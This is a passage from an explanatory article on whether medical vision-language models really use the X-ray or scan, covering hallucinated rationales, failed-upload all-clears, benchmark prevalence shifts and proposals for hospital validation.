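Warning models that the anatomy might be unusual raised accuracy on the rare images by 4 to 14 points for seven of eight models, but lowered it by 6 points for the eighth. When the prompt wrongly suggested rare anatomy, models failed on typical images. Mayer and colleagues infer that clinical notes could influence a model in the same way, so a mistake in a referral letter might override a clear scan.

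On a small set of questions about clinical decisions, though, three models did much better on rare anatomy than on typical anatomy. They tended to choose the more cautious option, which was right for the rare cases and wrong for the typical ones. Their overall scores were close to what a rule that ignored the images would get, so a good score on unusual patients can also be ungrounded.

Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and may do better.

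### What the checking clinician sees

Having a clinician check every answer helps only if the clinician can tell which answers to distrust. HuatuoGPT often wrote that the lungs were "well-expanded" on X-rays that showed a pneumothorax, a description that would be accurate for a healthy patient. Qwen described the sign of a collapsed lung and then wrote that it was absent. Qwen's average confidence on the pneumothorax questions was 97.6%, but it was right only half the time.

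If 20 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, a doctor working alone might find 16 and miss 4. A model that always answers no would be 98% accurate, but it would correct none of the doctor's misses because it would also answer no for those 4 patients. If the doctor trusted the model's explanations and dropped 2 of the 16 correct diagnoses, patients would be worse off than without the model.

Correct diagnoses can also come with false details. In 68% to 74% of their responses, the three versions of Qwen that Zafar and colleagues tested described something in the image that was not in the question. If a model correctly names dermatomyositis but invents an eyelid rash, and a clinician copies its explanation into the patient's record, the next doctor may assume a colleague saw the rash.

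Failed uploads are a related danger. *Mirage* found that models can describe images that nobody sent. Kale and Bajwa gave their models a plain grey image in place of the X-ray, and every model answered no. A clinician who didn't know the upload had failed would read that as an all-clear. If uploads failed for 100 patients and 5 had the disease, all 5 would get a false all-clear. The other 95 would get correct answers, and a score based only on final answers would count those as successes. Hospital software can prevent this by checking that the file is a readable X-ray before the model runs.

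### The case for accuracy without explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they could see that it worked. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that diagnostic software deserves similar treatment, and that proven accuracy can matter more than an explanation. The explanations critics ask for have to connect a decision to causes and effects in the body. Medical knowledge of these is often incomplete, so doctors already make many decisions they couldn't explain this way. Insisting on explanations could deny patients a more accurate tool.

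The evidence about rationales supports part of this argument. Requiring a model to explain its answer gives patients little protection if the model can write a convincing explanation for an answer it would have given anyway.

Many tests of grounding don't require the model to explain its answer. Swapping the X-ray, or scoring the model separately on patients without chest drains, measures accuracy under conditions that the original benchmark left out. Someone who cares mainly about accuracy has good reason to want those results.

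London's defence is strongest when a hospital has tested the finished system on its own patients as they arrive. The test should include patients with poor images and failed uploads, and doctors should establish the true diagnosis without relying on the system. In the hospital where 10% of patients have the cue, such a test would measure the 59% directly, even if nobody knew the cue existed. Doctors should also use the system during the test as they would in practice, because patients depend on the decisions doctors make with it. The hospital would need to repeat the test after changes such as a new X-ray machine, which could make a cue more or less common.

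Even an accurate average can hide a group that the system serves badly. If 60% of a hospital's patients have the cue, the system can be right for 79% of all patients but only 55% of those without the cue. A pneumothorax detector tested on all inpatients could do well by relying on chest drains and still be of little use for new arrivals. Rare groups are even harder to assess. A trial with 2,000 patients would include only about four with a horseshoe kidney, and finding 50 would take about 25,000 patients, so a targeted test like the one by Mayer and colleagues is much more practical.

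A benchmark score doesn't provide this kind of validation. The benchmark's makers choose the cases and often supply answer options, which clinics don't have. Diseases may also be much more or less common in the benchmark than in the hospital, which changes the right answer even when no shortcut is involved. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from breast imaging. A model reports a 70% probability that a scan belongs in the "probably benign" category and a 30% probability that it belongs in a more suspicious one. The model comes from a clinic where the two categories occur in a ratio of 90 to 10. In a clinic where the ratio is 60 to 40, the odds of "probably benign" are six times lower, so the probabilities for the same scan become 28% and 72%. This changes the most likely category and raises the estimated risk of cancer from 2.5% to 4.6%.

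Humpherys and Jones also question whether benchmarks should score the most likely diagnosis. In another hypothetical case, a patient with chest discomfort has a 52% chance of acid reflux and a 30% chance of one of three dangerous conditions. The patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is 5.6%, compared with 0.1% for people who have reflux. If this patient turns out to have reflux, a benchmark will mark "reflux" correct, but sending the patient home based on that answer alone would have been reckless.

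### From test results to patient outcomes

It is much less clear how well grounding measures predict harm to patients. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* and the tests of agents that order scans both used stored cases and didn't measure what happened to patients afterwards. Mayer and colleagues say that their results don't directly show worse performance on clinically relevant tasks for patients with rare anatomy. A hospital couldn't use these studies to estimate how many diagnoses would be missed at a luck rate of 30%.

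Zech and colleagues come closest to making the connection. Their rule based only on the hospital is a kind of blind test, and its high score was a sign that the classifier would score below 0.931 elsewhere. But the study covered only one disease and used stored X-rays, and the Indiana collection had only 39 pneumonia cases.

Kale and Bajwa's results also suggest a link between responding to the image and finding disease. They measured how much more often a model changed its answer when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label than when the same X-ray was slightly altered. Across all seven findings, the difference was 46 points for Lingshu and 42 for MedGemma. For HuatuoGPT and Qwen, the two models that missed every pneumothorax, it was only 9 and 8. The link is partly automatic, because a model that always answers no won't change its answer after a swap and won't find any disease.

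Hospitals could test whether ungrounded correct answers predict diagnostic errors. They would measure blind accuracy, swap results and luck rates for several systems before using them, then record missed diagnoses and false alarms at each site. If those first three measures predicted the errors better than benchmark accuracy did, hospitals would have good reason to use them when choosing a system.
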